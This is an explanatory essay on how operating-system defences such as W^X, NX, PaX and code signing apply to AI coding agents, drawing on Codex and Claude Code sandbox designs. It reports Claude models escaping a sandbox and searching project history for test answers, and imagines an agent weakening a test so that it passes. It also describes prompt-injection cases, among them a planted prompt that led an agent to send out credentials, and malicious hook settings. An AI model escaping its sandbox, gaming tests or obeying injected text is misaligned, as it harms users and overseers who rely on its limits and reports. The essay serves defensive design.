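# Controlling code that AI agents write and run

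## How computers and coding agents create new code while running

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, combines a language model with software that lets the model edit files and run commands in a loop. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again, often within seconds and often after reading text that strangers wrote. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) calls such agents brute-force tools for solving coding problems. Willison considers the shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, their most powerful tool, because an agent that can run shell commands can do anything its user could do with them.

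Software that produces new code while running is much older than language models. Browsers do it when they run the scripts on a web page, and for decades attackers have made programs run instructions that no developer put there. In response, operating systems and browsers restrict which memory may hold code, verify signatures on programs, harden compilers and check the path that execution takes. Whether these protections can also control a coding agent depends on how each one defines code and whom it was designed to stop. Both depend on how a computer stores and runs code.

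### Instructions and data in one memory

In 1946 Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann observed in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* that a general-purpose machine has to store both the numbers it works on and its instructions, which they called "orders". One memory can hold both if the orders are encoded as numbers and the machine can tell the two apart. They also wanted programs to alter their own orders. In their example, a machine that looks up values in a table works out while it runs where the right values are, then writes that location into the order that will fetch them.

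Processors still follow this plan. Machine code is the numeric form of the instructions that a processor executes directly. *Kernel*, a set of course notes from Harvard's CS 61, gives the two-byte example `eb fe`, written in hexadecimal. The first byte means "jump by the following distance", and the second stands for minus two, which sends the processor back to the start of the same instruction, so it loops forever. In a photograph, the same two bytes could be the numbers 235 and 254, recording part of the image. Portland State University's *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations* stresses that no hardware tag separates instruction bytes from user input. Bytes act as code once the processor tries to execute them.

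The hardware does provide a coarser kind of label. It divides memory into pages, which are 4,096 bytes each on ordinary PC processors, and keeps a few permission bits for each page. One bit controls whether a program may write to the page, and another can forbid execution of anything on it. These bits apply to the whole page and don't record who supplied its contents or why.

The kernel, the part of the operating system that runs with full control of the machine, sets the bits. Everything else runs as a process without that control. A program is a file on disk, and a process is one live run of it, with its own view of memory. A process can do arithmetic and move data around its own memory on its own, but to open a file, start another process or use the network, it has to make a system call. It puts the number of the service it wants in an agreed place, then executes a special instruction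 that passes control to the kernel at a fixed entry point. The kernel checks the request and either carries it out or refuses it. According to *Mechanism* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), most operating systems offer a few hundred of these calls. Nearly all the harm that code can do beyond its own memory goes through them.

A compiler translates the source text that programmers write into machine code before the program runs. An interpreter is a program that instead reads the source text, or a compact version of it, and performs each step itself. Shell commands and most Python scripts run this way. The processor and its permission bits treat such a script as plain data. The executable pages contain the interpreter's machine code, which stays the same whether the script sorts a list or deletes a home folder.

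A just-in-time (JIT) compiler sits between these two designs. Because interpretation is slow, it produces machine code while the program is running, usually for the parts that run most often. Node.js, the usual program for running JavaScript outside a browser, contains a JIT compiler. Every major browser also had one by 2013, according to *SoK*, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues' survey of attacks on memory. A JIT compiler legitimately needs to put new instructions into memory and have the processor run them, which is also what an attacker wants to do.

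### Arbitrary code execution

Arbitrary code execution means that an attacker can make a machine run instructions of the attacker's choosing. The classic method is memory corruption. In languages such as C, the programmer must check that incoming data fits the space set aside for it. If a server copies a name from a web request into a space that is too small, the extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory. That memory may hold the address where the processor will continue when the current function ends. An attacker who chooses the bytes carefully can replace this address with the location of instructions sent in the same request.

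Szekeres and colleagues count such an attack as successful as soon as the attacker's code starts, but add that the attacker usually needs system calls to accomplish anything. The hijacked process can make these calls with whatever rights it already had. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warns in its guidance that the code may run with the same privilege as the system's owner. Memory corruption has persisted despite many countermeasures, and Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, still rank it among the most severe threats to software.

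In a code injection attack, a bug in a legitimate program lets input turn into instructions. A coding agent turns input into code without a bug, because its users want it to read a request, a file or an error message and respond with code that will run. Any protection that works by stopping input from becoming code therefore has to be rethought for coding agents.

### The agent loop

The model in a coding agent only produces text. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that when people say a model "uses a tool", the model is proposing a tool call that it cannot execute on its own. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, executes the call by turning the model's output into file edits and commands, then returns the results.

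Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in OpenAI's agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling each one, a description of the files and network the agent may use, the current folder and the user's request.
2. The model receives the prompt and emits text, which is either a final message or a tool request. A request names a tool, such as `shell`, and gives its arguments, such as the command `cat README.md` and the folder to run it in.
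3. The harness parses the request and carries it out, in this case by starting a process that prints the contents of the file.
4. The harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The old prompt survives intact as the beginning of the new one.

The loop stops when the model returns a message without a tool request. One task can take hundreds of rounds. The harness can use very simple parsing to find the requests. Willison's *How coding agents work* describes a harness that tells the model to wrap each request in a marker and then finds the marker, probably with a text-search pattern. The model also sends file edits as text that names a file and a change, and the harness applies them to the workspace, the project folder that the agent may read and change.

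The model can act only through the harness, so the harness is an obvious place to decide whether something may be executed. But it can check only the text of a command, before the command starts. The new process then makes its own system calls and can start further processes, and the harness checks none of these.

Step 4 has a different weakness. A command's output joins the same sequence of text as the user's instructions, much as input and instructions share one memory in a computer. Codex labels each message in a prompt with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) and gives tool output its own type. But these labels can't reliably stop a model from following instructions in tool output, the way a permission bit stops a processor from executing a page of memory. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, instructions and training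 shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it could do.

### Four routes from text to running code

A coding agent creates new code most directly by issuing a shell command. The model writes the command, the harness passes it to the shell, and the shell interprets it. The command can be a complete program, with loops and downloads, and doesn't have to be saved as a file.

An agent can also write a script to a file and then run it with an interpreter. The command that reaches the harness may be as short as `node check.js`. The code that matters is in the file, which the agent may have written several rounds earlier with a tool that only edits text.

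A third route is through project files that another tool executes later. Test files are the clearest example because test runners execute them, but build configurations and editor settings can also contain commands. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in Claude Code that involved such files. In the most direct one, an attacker put a settings file in a repository (a project folder with a tracked history of changes). The file defined a hook, which is a command that runs automatically at a set moment. Claude Code read project settings at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so the attacker's command ran without the user's consent. Anthropic fixed this by delaying reading the settings until after the user accepts. An agent with permission to edit the workspace can write the same kind of file as the attacker did.

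The last route is the installed package, which is code that somebody else has published. JavaScript projects list their packages in a file called `package.json` and get them mainly through npm, a package manager. Packages can include install hooks, which are scripts that run during installation. Until the middle of 2026, npm ran these scripts by default for every package a project depended on, directly or indirectly. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) describes how an attacker exploited this default through axios, a widely used library for web requests. The attacker published a harmless package, released a malicious version of it eighteen hours later, and made a compromised release of axios depend on that package. Anyone who installed that axios release also installed a tool that gave the attacker remote access.

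npm version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, reverses the default: a dependency's install scripts run only if the project explicitly allows them. The block has to reach further than the scripts themselves. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) points out that a package with no install script at all can still trigger a compilation step if it contains a certain build file, and version 12 stops that as well.

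This change closes the automatic path, but an agent can reopen it. According to npm's documentation, the list of approved packages is in `package.json`, and a single command adds an entry. An agent allowed to edit that file or run npm commands can therefore approve packages itself, unless something outside the project prevents it. The change also does not restrict a package's main code, which runs as soon as the project loads it.

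### Where harmful code comes from

Prompt injection is text that someone places where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text may be in a web page, a source file or a tool's output. Anthropic gives the example of a README, a project's introductory file, that contains malicious instructions. A GitHub connector can load that file into the prompt even if the connector itself has been approved and checked for malware.

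Harmful code can come from an outside attacker who plants such text, from the user, or from the model itself. Users ask agents to get around checks they find annoying or to run destructive commands they do not understand, and some intend harm. A model can also take a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox (an environment, enforced from outside, that limits what code can reach) to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. According to Anthropic, stronger models misread situations less often but are better at finding ways around a restriction that nobody thought to write down.

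Some real cases are hard to classify. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee launched Claude Code with the prompt, and the agent complied. Anthropic classes this as direct prompt injection, because the attacker's words arrived through the user. Within the harness, the prompt looked like a user request, and the resulting command would have been the same if the user had intended it or the model had come up with it unprompted.

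### A repair job

For example, a small JavaScript project might have a failing test for a function that reads dates. A stranger has filed an issue report that describes the fault and recommends a date-handling package, and the user asks a coding agent to fix the problem. The agent reads the report, edits the function, the test and the manifest, installs the package, runs the tests and proposes a commit, which is a set of changes recorded in the project's history.

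| Step | What runs | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue report | Nothing new, but the report joins the prompt | The stranger wrote the text |
| Edit source, test and `package.json` | Only the harness's own editing tool | The model wrote the edits, which wait on disk |
| Install the package | npm, plus any install hooks that `package.json` allows | The package's publishers |
| Run the tests | The test command in `package.json`, which loads the test, the function and the package | The model, the publishers and earlier developers |
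| Propose a commit | Only the version-control tool; colleagues' machines run the changes later | Everyone above |

Each source of harm can enter through these ordinary steps. The stranger's report may include a "set-up step" that is really an attack. The user, tired of prompts, may have told the agent to approve every install hook. The model may weaken the test until it passes and leave the function broken. The command `npm test` runs whatever the manifest currently lists as the test command, so a user's approval from before the edit still applies afterward, even though the command now runs different code.

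### Five questions for any mechanism

Protections as different as a permission bit and a package manager's approval list become comparable when the same five questions go to each.

1. What counts as code? A rule about executable memory pages covers the output of a JIT compiler and misses a Python script. A rule about files misses a program that the model types straight into the shell.
2. Who may create it? The answer might be nobody once a program has started, or one particular compiler, or the holder of a signing key. For the repair job it has to include the model, or the agent cannot work.
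3. Where is the checkpoint, and can it be skipped? Processor, kernel, package manager and harness are all candidates. Claude Code's question about trusting a folder was a checkpoint that malicious settings could get past, because it came too late.
4. Which attacker does the mechanism assume? A defence against strangers who send malformed input may take the program itself to be honest, and then it has no answer to a careless user or a misbehaving model.
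5. What can approved code still do? Once `npm test` has permission to run, the test, the function and the date package can all read any file that the user can read, unless some separate limit stops them.

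## Separating what can be written from what can be run

W^X, short for "write xor execute", is the rule that a region of memory may be writable or executable but not both at once. Its designers had one kind of attacker in mind, an outsider who sends a legitimate program instructions disguised as ordinary input. The rule treats whatever is on an executable page as code, and the processor and kernel together keep new bytes off those pages. Applying the rule literally to a coding agent would stop the agent from working. A narrower version is useful, and some products already enforce parts of it.

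### Page permissions and the NX bit

Programs on Unix-like systems ask the kernel for memory with three separate permissions: read, write and execute. W^X leaves three useful combinations.

| What the page holds | Read | Write | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Constants, such as fixed text | Yes | No | No |
| Working data | Yes | Yes | No |

Separate protection for constants came late. Most systems used to keep constants alongside machine code, where an attacker could make the processor execute them. OpenBSD, a free operating system focused on security, gave constants their own pages in 2003. Its founder, Theo de Raadt, explained in *recent security changes in openbsd* (2003) that an attacker might otherwise find and run data that happens to look like useful instructions.

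The rule needs a processor that can block execution of a page while still letting the program read it. For years the most common processors couldn't do this. The page table is the kernel's list of a process's pages and their permissions. On 32-bit x86 chips it had a bit for writing but none for execution, so a program could execute any page it could read. According to de Raadt, OpenBSD could at best pick a single address in a program's memory on these chips and forbid execution above it. This protected the stack, where running functions keep their working data, and "not much else".

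AMD added the missing bit in its 64-bit processors and named it NX, for "no execute". It is the highest bit of each page's 64-bit entry in the page table. If the bit is 0, the processor may run what is on the page. If it is 1, any attempt to fetch an instruction from the page makes the processor pass control to the kernel, which normally ends the process. Intel calls the same feature XD, and ARM has a version called XN.

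### A buffer overflow with and without the rule

*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) explains that an attacker who exploits a memory bug must divert the program from its normal course and then make it do what the attacker wants. W^X makes the second task harder but does not prevent the diversion.

In the earlier example of a server that copies an overlong name, the attacker's machine code is on the stack, and the overwritten address, called the return address, points to it. Without W^X, the processor jumps to that code and executes it, which gives the attacker all the server's rights.

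With W^X, events are the same up to the jump. But the injected bytes are on a writable page, which can't also be executable, so the processor stops at the first injected instruction and the kernel terminates the server. The bug is still there, so the attacker can crash the server again by repeating the request, but none of the attacker's code has run.

A running program can also ask to change the permissions on its pages with the `mprotect` system call, and it can ask for new memory with `mmap`. In 2003, OpenBSD aimed to prevent any page from being writable and executable at the same time. That goal still allows a page to be writable first and executable a moment later.

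PaX, a set of security patches for the Linux kernel, took the rule further. Its developers saw it as a case of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the powers its work requires. They argued that a program that doesn't need to generate code while running should not be able to. PaX therefore controls how the permissions on a region of memory can change, as well as what they are now.

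To do this, PaX describes each region by four yes-or-no properties: writable now, executable now, able to become writable, and able to become executable. These give 16 combinations. The ordinary kernel already excludes some, since a region that is writable now must also count as able to be writable. Of those that remain, PaX accepts a region that is or may become writable, or one that is or may become executable, but never a mixture. In practice it refuses four kinds of request:

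- to create executable memory that does not come from a file;
- to load a file into memory as both writable and executable;
- to make executable memory writable, with an exception for some older shared libraries;
- to make non-executable memory executable.

Refusals like these are now common enough that programmers' manuals mention them. The GNU C Library's *Memory Protection* warns that a system may not allow memory to be both writable and executable, and may reject a later request to make a writable region executable.

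The remaining way to get new code into a process is to write a file to disk and then load that file into memory as code. PaX's developers knew about this route and left it to other access controls, calling it "beyond the scope of the PaX project". The route is less direct for an attacker inside a web server, because the server may have no reason to write and load program files. A coding agent does much the same thing every time it saves a program and runs it.

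### From PaX to Windows

The earliest versions of the defence covered only the stack. A Linux patch by the security researcher Solar Designer made the stack non-executable, which helped because attackers usually put their code there. PaX extended the protection to the rest of a program's working memory. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Mandatory W^X in userland*, PaX first appeared in October 2000 and gained its restrictions on permission changes a month later.

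OpenBSD's developers announced and named W^X in January 2003. They had found that normal programs had memory that was both writable and executable, mainly because shared libraries kept two frequently updated tables next to their code or data. Moving those tables to separate pages fixed most of the problem. When a user asked how the changes would affect software installation, de Raadt replied, "Zero. It's invisible." Only the text editor Emacs had problems with the changes, and the developers had worked around them.

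Hardware limited the first release. eWeek's *OpenBSD Gets Harder to Crack* reported that version 3.3 applied the rule on SPARC, Alpha and PA-RISC processors but not yet on x86 or PowerPC, which most people used. Version 3.4 added a limit for 32-bit x86 in November 2003, which OpenBSD (2003) described as "best effort". Microsoft followed in August 2004 with Data Execution Prevention (DEP) in Windows XP Service Pack 2. DEP used the NX bit on processors that had one, and by default it covered only essential Windows services. The main Linux kernel added support for the bit that month.

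The stricter rule against changing a page from writable to executable took much longer to spread. In April 2003 de Raadt argued that PaX's version broke POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. Until May 2016, OpenBSD by default still let ordinary programs use memory that was writable and executable at the same time. Microsoft added Arbitrary Code Guard, which stops unsigned writable pages from becoming executable, in February 2017.

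Compatibility problems caused much of the delay. PaX's restrictions broke Java and some programs whose compilers placed small pieces of code on the stack. Its developers supplied a tool for turning off individual protections for one program at a time, but conceded that they could guarantee nothing about exempted programs. These programs include JIT compilers, which browsers depend on.

### Reusing code that is already there

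Under W^X, attackers could still divert a program but could not supply it with new instructions, so they began to use the instructions it already had. Nearly every Unix program loads the standard C library, libc, which contains functions for making system calls. In a return-into-libc attack, the attacker redirects the program to one of these functions and chooses the data it will work on. Shacham credits this idea, too, to Solar Designer. The NX bit does not block the attack because no new code enters memory.

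PaX's developers expected this response. In their overview, PaX sorts attacks into three levels:

1. The attacker introduces new code and runs it.
2. The attacker runs existing code out of its original order.
3. The attacker runs existing code in its original order, but with data of the attacker's choosing.

W^X stops attackers from introducing new code, but not from reusing code that is already there. The developers still considered it useful. A system needs both W^X and a defence against code reuse, because an attacker blocked from one method can switch to the other. PaX also placed the parts of a program at random positions in memory, so that an attacker would have to guess where the useful code was. Wrong guesses would usually crash the program and attract attention.

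Many defenders also believed that reuse was a weaker attack than injection, and Shacham gives two reasons why. They thought an attacker could call one library function after another but could not make the attack branch or loop, and that the maintainers of libc could remove the functions attackers found most useful.

Shacham's 2007 paper refuted both points. Its technique, return-oriented programming, uses fragments of two or three instructions instead of calling whole functions. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues explain in *Return-Oriented Programming* that each fragment ends in a return instruction, which lets the attacker chain them together. With a suitable set of fragments, the attacker can perform any computation, including branches and loops.

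Many of the fragments exist by accident. Instructions on x86 processors vary in length and have no separators, so a processor that starts reading in the middle of one instruction may find a different, valid one. Shacham compares them to English printed without spaces, where a reader who starts at a different letter can find "dress" inside "address". Shacham's search of the C library from one Linux distribution found thousands of usable sequences. Removing particular functions from the library would not get rid of them. Processors with instructions of fixed length and position don't have accidental fragments, but Shacham warned that the intended instructions might still be enough for an attack.

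W^X cannot help here because, as *Return-Oriented Programming* (Shacham, Buchanan and colleagues, 2008) points out, the fragments are already in memory marked executable. Shacham concluded that W^X was "much less useful than previously thought". That judgment fits W^X on its own and is compatible with PaX's case for combining defences. Assembling fragments also takes more care than sending ready-made code. Still, once an attacker controls a program, a rule about new code does not limit what the code already in memory can do.

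### Three premises, tested on an agent's files

W^X suits ordinary programs because three assumptions hold for them. The hardware can distinguish code from data once the kernel has set the permission bits. Programs seldom need to turn data into code while they run. And to do so, a program must make a system call, which the kernel can deny.

The permission bits on memory pages are of little use for the files in an agent's workspace. The processor treats a script as data, so the bits cannot stop `node check.js` from running a file that the agent has just written. Unix-like systems also have an execute permission for files, but an interpreter only needs permission to read the script. In PaX's terms, the interpreter is existing code that runs in its original order with data that somebody else has chosen. PaX's developers left most of the work on that level for the future.

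An agent may not need a script. One shell command can chain together installed programs to produce a result that none of their developers intended, even though each program works as designed. This closely resembles return-oriented programming. A ban on new program files would not prevent it.

The premise about ordinary programs fails more completely for coding agents. Emacs was an awkward exception in 2003, but a coding agent's whole job is to turn text into running code. Its developers also can't list in advance the programs it will need. David Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI considered AppContainer, a Windows sandbox for applications that know from the start what they must access. OpenAI decided against it because Codex uses shells, Git (the usual version-control tool), Python, package managers, build tools and any other programs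 the agent decides it needs. By PaX's own standard of least privilege, such an agent qualifies for an exemption, and PaX makes no promises about exempted programs.

The system-call premise partly holds. Writing a file and starting a process both require system calls, which the kernel can refuse. But turning text into code requires no separate call. When an interpreter opens a file, the request doesn't indicate whether the contents will be run as a program or read as data. On some systems, interpreters are supposed to check before running a file, but not all do. So for script files, the kernel has no equivalent of `mprotect` where it can block the change from text to code. It can still refuse writes to particular folders and limit what a process can reach after it starts.

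The difference between OpenBSD's original rule and PaX's stricter one also matters for files. If an operating system applied the weaker rule to them, no file could be writable and runnable at the same moment. Without breaking that rule, an agent could finish writing a test, give up its permission to write the file, and run it, so the rule would provide no protection. The stricter rule would protect a great deal by never letting anything the agent has written run, but the agent could never find out whether its repair worked.

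### What a literal ban does on Android

Android has applied a version of the stricter rule to files since Android 10 came out in 2019. Each app can write to its own home directory, and Android Developers' *Behavior changes* calls running files from that directory "a W^X violation". Apps built for Android 10 or later cannot start a program from there with `execve`, the system call that loads a program file into a process. They are supposed to load only the machine code that came in their own packages.

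Most apps lose nothing under this rule, because their code arrives when the user installs or updates them. The rule is a problem for Termux, a terminal and developer environment that lets people download command-line programs to a phone and run them. Google's Play Store required apps to be built for Android 10, but Termux's developers concluded that they could not do this and kept building it for Android 9. Termux therefore stopped receiving updates through the Play Store, and its developers sent users to another app store.

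Termux still works because Android exempts apps built for the older version. Termux (2024) warned that a future Android release may end this exemption, "which will break Termux completely". Android 14 already showed a warning when users opened an app built for a version older than Android 9. There were plans to raise this threshold, after which Termux users would see the warning too.

A coding agent works more like Termux than like an ordinary phone app. The Android rule would be too strict for it, because the agent couldn't run programs it had compiled in its workspace. The rule would also be too loose on scripts, because it only bans starting a program file directly. An interpreter included in the app's package could still read a script from the home directory and run it.

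### Execution with more authority than the agent

A code injection attack does damage because the program has more authority than the attacker. The attacker can only send requests to the server, but the server can read its customers' records. Shacham describes exploitation as making the program take actions the attacker chooses "with its credentials". W^X blocks one way for a party with less authority to write instructions that a party with more authority will carry out.

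Most of what an agent runs does not undermine the rule's purpose. If an agent writes a test and runs it in the same sandbox, the test can reach only the files and network connections that the agent could already reach with a shell command. The same file may reach more if it runs outside the sandbox, for example in the user's own terminal, through a Git command, on a build server that holds the passwords for publishing software, or on a colleague's computer.

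A narrower form of the memory rule therefore still applies to agents. Nothing with more authority than the agent may run what the agent can write. If a file the agent wrote has to run with more authority, as a finished repair does, someone entitled to use that authority needs to check it first.

Unlike literal W^X, this rule covers scripts and settings that name commands, as well as machine code. It also applies whether a stranger, a careless user or the model itself made the file harmful. But it depends on knowing which programs will later read the file and what those programs can do. Page permissions don't require this knowledge, because the processor checks every instruction fetch.

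The rule also has to outlast the agent's session, because a file the agent writes on Monday may run on Thursday, when the user opens a new terminal. Files that contain only English instructions can affect a later agent in the same way. Anthropic warns that malicious text in a product's memory, a workspace or `CLAUDE.md` (a file of standing instructions for Claude Code) reloads each time the agent starts. The text can then steer a session that has wider permissions than the one in which it arrived.

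Windows already addresses part of this problem by labelling processes and files with integrity levels. A process at a low level cannot write to an object at a higher one, even if the ordinary permissions would allow it. According to Wiesen, OpenAI considered running Codex at low integrity and labelling the workspace low as well. But that label would have let every other low-integrity process, the least trusted on the computer, write to the user's real project. OpenAI instead gave write access to an identity that belongs only to the Codex sandbox.

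### Protected folders

By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in a version-controlled workspace without asking. Literal W^X would forbid this combination, and the narrower rule permits it because the commands run inside the agent's own sandbox. But a few folders inside the workspace matter to programs outside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists three that stay read-only, along with everything in them:

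- `.git`, which holds the project's history and Git's settings, and can also hold hooks that Git runs, for example just before a commit;
- `.codex`, which can hold project settings for Codex itself;
- `.agents`, which can hold further material for agents.

If `.git` is a file that points to a folder elsewhere, both the file and that folder are read-only. Protecting only the file would leave the hooks in the folder exposed. The documented protection for `.codex` and `.agents` applies when the folder already exists. A complete rule would also cover folders that don't exist yet, because creating a settings file can have the same effect as editing one.

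OpenAI's *if .codex is a sub-folder of a writable root*, a note on a change to the Codex source, describes a test of the restriction in which writes to a Codex settings file and to Git's pre-commit hook both had to fail. At that point the restriction worked only on macOS. On Windows, Wiesen's team built it from two permission checks, so a write by the sandbox succeeds only if both the user's account and the special sandbox identity are allowed to make it. The sandbox identity can write to the workspace, but the set-up program explicitly denies it write access to the three folders.

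In both designs the operating system blocks the action, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether the model recognises a malicious instruction. The list is the weaker part because it covers only the programs its writers thought of, and a developer's computer has many others that read project files. Build tools, editors and test runners all have settings that can specify commands to run, and a new extension can add another such setting without the agent's developers knowing.

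By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the current folder and its subfolders, but a user can add other locations. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns against adding folders that hold the programs a user runs by name, system configuration folders, or shell start-up files such as `.bashrc` and `.zshrc`. A shell runs the commands in its start-up file whenever the user opens a terminal, so a line the agent added there would later run with the user's full permissions.

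According to the same documentation, Claude Code combines the lists of writable folders from every settings file that applies, so a project's settings can add locations to those the user chose. Anyone who can edit the project settings may therefore be able to widen the sandbox for a later session, which is a good reason to keep those settings out of the agent's reach. The documentation also explains that the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, while the harness's built-in editing tools follow separate permissions, so a team that wants to protect a file has to restrict access in both the sandbox settings and the tool permissions.

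Those precautions are not always enough. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that four coding agents had written files that trusted programs outside the agents' sandboxes then ran.

### Settings that ran before the user agreed

The harness has more authority than the agent's sandbox, and it reads files from the workspace. The flaw in Claude Code's trust prompt let a stranger's hook run before the user had accepted the folder. This broke the narrower rule even though no agent had written anything, because the stranger could write to a repository and the harness ran with the rights of the user who had copied that repository.

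Three of the reports Anthropic received had this structure, with different inputs. The fix delayed reading project settings as well as running their commands, since a program can also go wrong while interpreting a malicious file. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

Codex may similarly start in read-only mode until the user explicitly trusts the folder, depending on the set-up. OpenAI also recommends read-only mode for folders without version control and automatic editing for those that have it. Version control makes it easier to see and undo an agent's changes, though it can't undo the effects of a command that has already run.

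A user answers a trust prompt based on what the folder contains at the time. The answer still applies after the user downloads a colleague's changes or an agent edits the settings. For settings that specify commands, a stricter design would record the contents the user accepted and ask again whenever they changed.

### The repair job, file by file

The narrower rule sorts the files in the earlier repair job by who may run them. The table assumes that a sandbox keeps the agent's commands inside the workspace.

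| File | May the agent write it? | Who may run it at once? | Who may run it later, and after what check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date function and its test | Yes | The agent, in the sandbox | The user, colleagues and the build server, after a person has read the changes |
| `package.json` | Yes | npm, in the sandbox | npm with wider access, after the user has read the test command and the list of approved install hooks |
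| The installed date package | Only by installing it | The agent, in the sandbox | The same people and machines as the function, after the team has accepted that version |
| Git's hooks and settings | No | Nobody on the agent's behalf | Git under the user's account, because only the user can change them |
| The agent's project settings | No | Nobody before the trust prompt | The harness, after the user has accepted their contents |
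| Editor and build-server settings | Only as a proposal | Nobody | The editor or the build server, after a person has approved that exact change |
| Shell start-up files | No | Nobody on the agent's behalf | The user's next terminal, because only the user can change them |

The function and the test cause the least trouble. The agent may rewrite and run them any number of times without approval for each attempt, since a bad version can only do what the agent could already do. The repair needs a check once it is finished and somebody wants to run it elsewhere.

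Installing the package is harder, because npm has to download it. Codex's default settings keep the network off, so the agent has to ask for access. The user sees a request to run `npm install`, but what this command does depends on `package.json`, which the agent may have just edited. If the edit approved the new package's install hook, the hook will run with the network access that the user has just granted. The user can't see this from the command alone, so the request should include the changes to `package.json`, and the harness should cancel the approval if the file is edited afterwards.

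Recording the commit raises a similar problem. Git saves a commit by writing to `.git`, which is read-only inside the Codex sandbox, so committing also needs permission to run outside the sandbox. Git then runs under the user's account and runs the project's pre-commit hook if there is one. The agent can't have changed the hook, but many hooks run the project's tests, and the agent may have changed the test command in `package.json`. If it has, the hook will run the agent's command outside the sandbox. The user needs either to read the test command and the files it loads before committing, or to have the hook run its tests inside the sandbox.

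Git identifies a commit by a hash of its exact contents, so any later edit by the agent produces a different commit. A colleague who approves a commit has therefore approved fixed text, and the build server can be set to run only approved commits. Approval moves the repair from a state in which the agent may write it to one in which others may run it. PaX blocks this change for memory because nobody checks the bytes in between. Someone has to review a repair that people want to use, and the result depends on how well that person reads the test, the function and seven or eight changed lines in a manifest.

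## Running only code that someone has vouched for

Code signing ties approval to a program's exact contents. A trusted party attaches a cryptographic signature to the code, and the system refuses to run code without one. Someone therefore has to examine the finished code before it runs. A software company can do that between building a release and shipping it, but a coding agent often runs its code seconds after writing it.

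### From a hash to a trusted program

Signing starts with a hash, a short string that a one-way function computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash. Apple's *Understanding the Code Signature* describes the rest of the process:

1. The developer's signing software hashes each part of the program, including its executable files, images and settings. Apple calls this collection of hashes the seal.
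2. The software encrypts the seal with the developer's private key, a secret that only the developer should hold. The result is the signature. It travels with the program, along with a certificate that contains the matching public key.
3. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for identities, has usually signed that certificate with its own key. A computer that trusts the authority can therefore trust the certificate, and through it the developer's signature. This is the chain of trust.
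4. To verify the program, the computer computes the hashes again and uses the public key to recover the originals. If they match, nobody has altered the program since someone with the private key signed it.

Developers can also issue their own certificates instead of getting them from the authority. The computer can then verify that two releases were signed with the same key, but not who holds that key.

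Apple acknowledges that a check at launch does not stop code injected later through a buffer overflow, because that code was not part of the program when macOS evaluated it. The program's file might also change after launch, and checking each page of memory helps with that. According to Apple's *TN3126*, a signature contains a separate hash for every page of code. When a process first needs a page, the kernel loads it from disk and can compare its contents with the signed hash. The kernel can therefore start a large program without hashing all of it first. On macOS the page check is optional for some programs, but Apple's "hardened runtime" setting turns it on by default.

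### Who decides on iOS, Windows and Linux

iPhones apply the strictest of these rules. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* explains that all executable code needs a signature made with an Apple-issued certificate. An app may load a signed library only if the library comes with the system or carries the same developer team identifier as the app. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* adds that the system checks every executable page as it loads. PaX's developers had left it to other access controls to stop a program from writing a file to disk and then loading it as code. Mandatory signing blocks this, with a narrow exception that Apple reserves for its own JIT compilation.

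On Windows, an organisation can use App Control for Business to enforce its own list of accepted programs and signers, which applies to administrators too. Code Integrity Guard applies a similar rule to a single process, which can then load only libraries signed by Microsoft or its app store. These lists need upkeep because certificates expire. Microsoft's *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* (2026) warns that some applications may fail as the company replaces its own certificates.

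On Linux, the machine's administrator makes the choice. The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash a file before the kernel uses it. The kernel then either logs the hash, or checks it against a stored hash or signature and refuses the file if the check fails.

### Origin, integrity and safety

A signature can support three claims: who made the code, that nobody has changed it since it was signed, and that someone judged it safe. The cryptography establishes that the code is unchanged. The signature reliably identifies the maker only if the certificate authority also checked the right person and that person kept the key secret. How well it supports the claim of safety depends on how carefully the signer checked the code, and the signer may not have checked it at all.

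Apple checks these claims separately. It verifies a developer's real-world identity before issuing a certificate, and reviews apps before they enter its store. On macOS, its notary service checks a program for malicious components and then signs a hash that identifies that exact program. The judgment about safety therefore carries Apple's signature, separate from the developer's. This judgment is still limited, since Apple describes its app review as helping to ensure that apps generally work as described and have no obvious bugs.

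It is easy to mistake a product's "verified" badge for evidence that the product is safe. *After the Party* (2026), a study of a public catalog of add-ons for agents, notes that signed records of how software was made certify something narrow, and that none certifies the software's safety or observed behaviour.

### The interpreter gap

Signing misses scripts for the same reason that page permissions do. An operating system that runs only signed programs will still run a signed interpreter, whatever script it receives. The kernel checks whether a script may run if someone types `./script.sh`, but it checks only the shell if they type `sh script.sh`. Signing therefore misses most of what a coding agent does, because the agent passes its code to an interpreter.

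Salaün (2024) wrote a remedy that was added to Linux in version 6.14 the following year. An interpreter can now use the `execveat` system call with the `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` flag to check whether the kernel would allow a file to be executed, without executing it. The interpreter is supposed to follow the result, so that a script is allowed or refused in the same way whether it is run directly or passed to the interpreter.

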